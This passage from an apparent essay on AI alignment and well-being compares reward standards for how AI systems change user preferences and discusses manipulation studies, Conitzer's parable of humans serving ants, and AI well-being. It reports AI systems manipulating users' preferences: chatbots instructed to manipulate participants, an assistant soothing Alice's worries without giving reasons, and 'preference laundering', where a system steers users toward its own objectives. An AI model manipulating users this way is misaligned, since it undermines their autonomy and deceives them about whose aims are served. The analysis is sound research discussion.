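| Standard | Preferences that judge the result | Main weakness |
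|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Approves any manipulation that wins people over |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock in old preferences or cause later misery |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
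| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, all of which must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | Often allows nothing except inaction |

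Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time come closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because the rater judges an answer after reading it and the answer may have influenced the judgement.

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's to show that relying on people's initial preferences is not a safe alternative. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it. A system that judges every later day by his original ambition will keep encouraging him no matter how miserable he gets. It also has an incentive to change his preferences, because fulfilling his ambition means making him a poet, which turns him against poetry.

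Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. The system then gains nothing from slow manipulation, but it also ignores delayed harms. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users distrust the recommendations later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

### Which changes are legitimate?

Carroll and colleagues prefer not to forbid all influence, because people go to teachers and therapists partly to change. Their ParetoUD standard allows a change only if the person would approve of the result under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that standard. If a system could give people almost any preferences, hardly any helpful action would pass, because the person would object to it under some of those preferences.

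More recent proposals judge how a preference changes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it may ignore. A later moral judgement has a better claim to be followed if it comes from careful thought about all the relevant information. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat alignment as regulating AI's influence on what people want. They say people's values should develop coherently and in ways they endorse on reflection. The changes should also be soundly based on evidence, involve no manipulation and leave people better able to direct their own lives.

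Endorsement on reflection isn't enough, because Alice endorses her new diet. The assistant went wrong by soothing her worries without giving her any reason to think them mistaken. If it had shown her good evidence that her old diet was needlessly strict, the same change would be unobjectionable. The requirement of a basis in evidence therefore explains most of the problem in her case, but it is harder to apply to tastes and ambitions, which people often acquire without evidence. Someone who comes to love opera because a friend kept taking her hasn't learned that she was wrong before, yet nobody would call the friend manipulative.

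All these standards also depart from the simple desire theory, because they treat two equally satisfied people differently depending on how they came to want what they have. A desire theorist could accept the standards as rules for AI systems and still insist that Alice is well off, much as Heathwood says of someone who takes up the Brand-New Life.

### How easily do AI systems change preferences?

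Language models can change people's minds when instructed to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in which researchers explicitly directed a model to manipulate participants. The odds that participants reversed a belief or preference were 1.4 to 3.4 times those in a comparison group without AI, depending on the subject. The effects on what people did with money were smaller, and clear in only one of the three subjects.

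Preferences can also shift when the system has no such instructions. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots lost much of their early lead over cold ones, partly because people came to find the cold ones more engaging. They conclude that short-term ratings, like those developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will approve of a warm chatbot in the long run.

Other preferences seem stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people saw the instructions they had written about 22 months earlier for how an AI model should behave. About 92% agreed that those instructions still represented their preferences. This is some evidence against the idea that using AI keeps changing what people want from it. But agreeing with an old answer is easier than writing the same one again, and people can keep their views about chatbots while changing their minds about food or politics.

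None of these results shows whether a system that people use for years, and that is rewarded when they are satisfied, would learn to change them as Alice's assistant did. Personalisation could make such changes easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for systems that learn what each user wants, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually steers users towards its own objectives and then appears to serve their wishes. For example, a company that wanted to sell more fast food could truthfully say that Alice keeps asking for it.

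### Options nobody can understand

A more capable system might also offer possibilities that people have no preferences about. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates this with imaginary memoirs of humans who serve ants. In one, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. In another, humans are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies die.

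In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel in spaceships at close to the speed of light, to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, because ants that could understand the options would have to be very different creatures. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be acting on its own opinion of what is good for them.

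The Council is applying a version of the informed-desire theory, which works well for the man who doesn't know that he is allergic to cherries. Telling him about the allergy changes little else about him, so we can be fairly confident about what he would then want. We can't be similarly confident about what an ant would want if it understood relativity, because it would have to become a different kind of creature to understand it. The problem may be less serious for humans, who can learn a great deal with help. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligent system would know little that people couldn't eventually grasp, but he isn't confident of it. If he is right to doubt this, then where people couldn't grasp the relevant facts, a system would have to rely on some other theory of well-being to promote their good, or leave those options alone and accept the lost benefits.

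### Do an AI system's own desires count?

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems may already have well-being. They discuss language agents, which add memory and planning to a language model. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agent wanted the party on most theories of desire. An ordinary desire theory therefore seems to imply that a successful party was good for it. The awareness requirement that Forrester defends in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* implies that the party was not good for the agent unless the agent is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if the experience machine shows that well-being can vary while experience stays the same, it is unclear why having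 well-being should require experience. A critic of hedonism can answer that only a conscious being can be well or badly off, even though some of what benefits it never enters its experience. The question remains open, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend extreme caution in treating systems that might have well-being. But even if they are right, a program's wish that patient B get the treatment should count no more than a distant well-wisher's. Otherwise B's friends could get B the treatment by running three copies of a program that wants B to have it.
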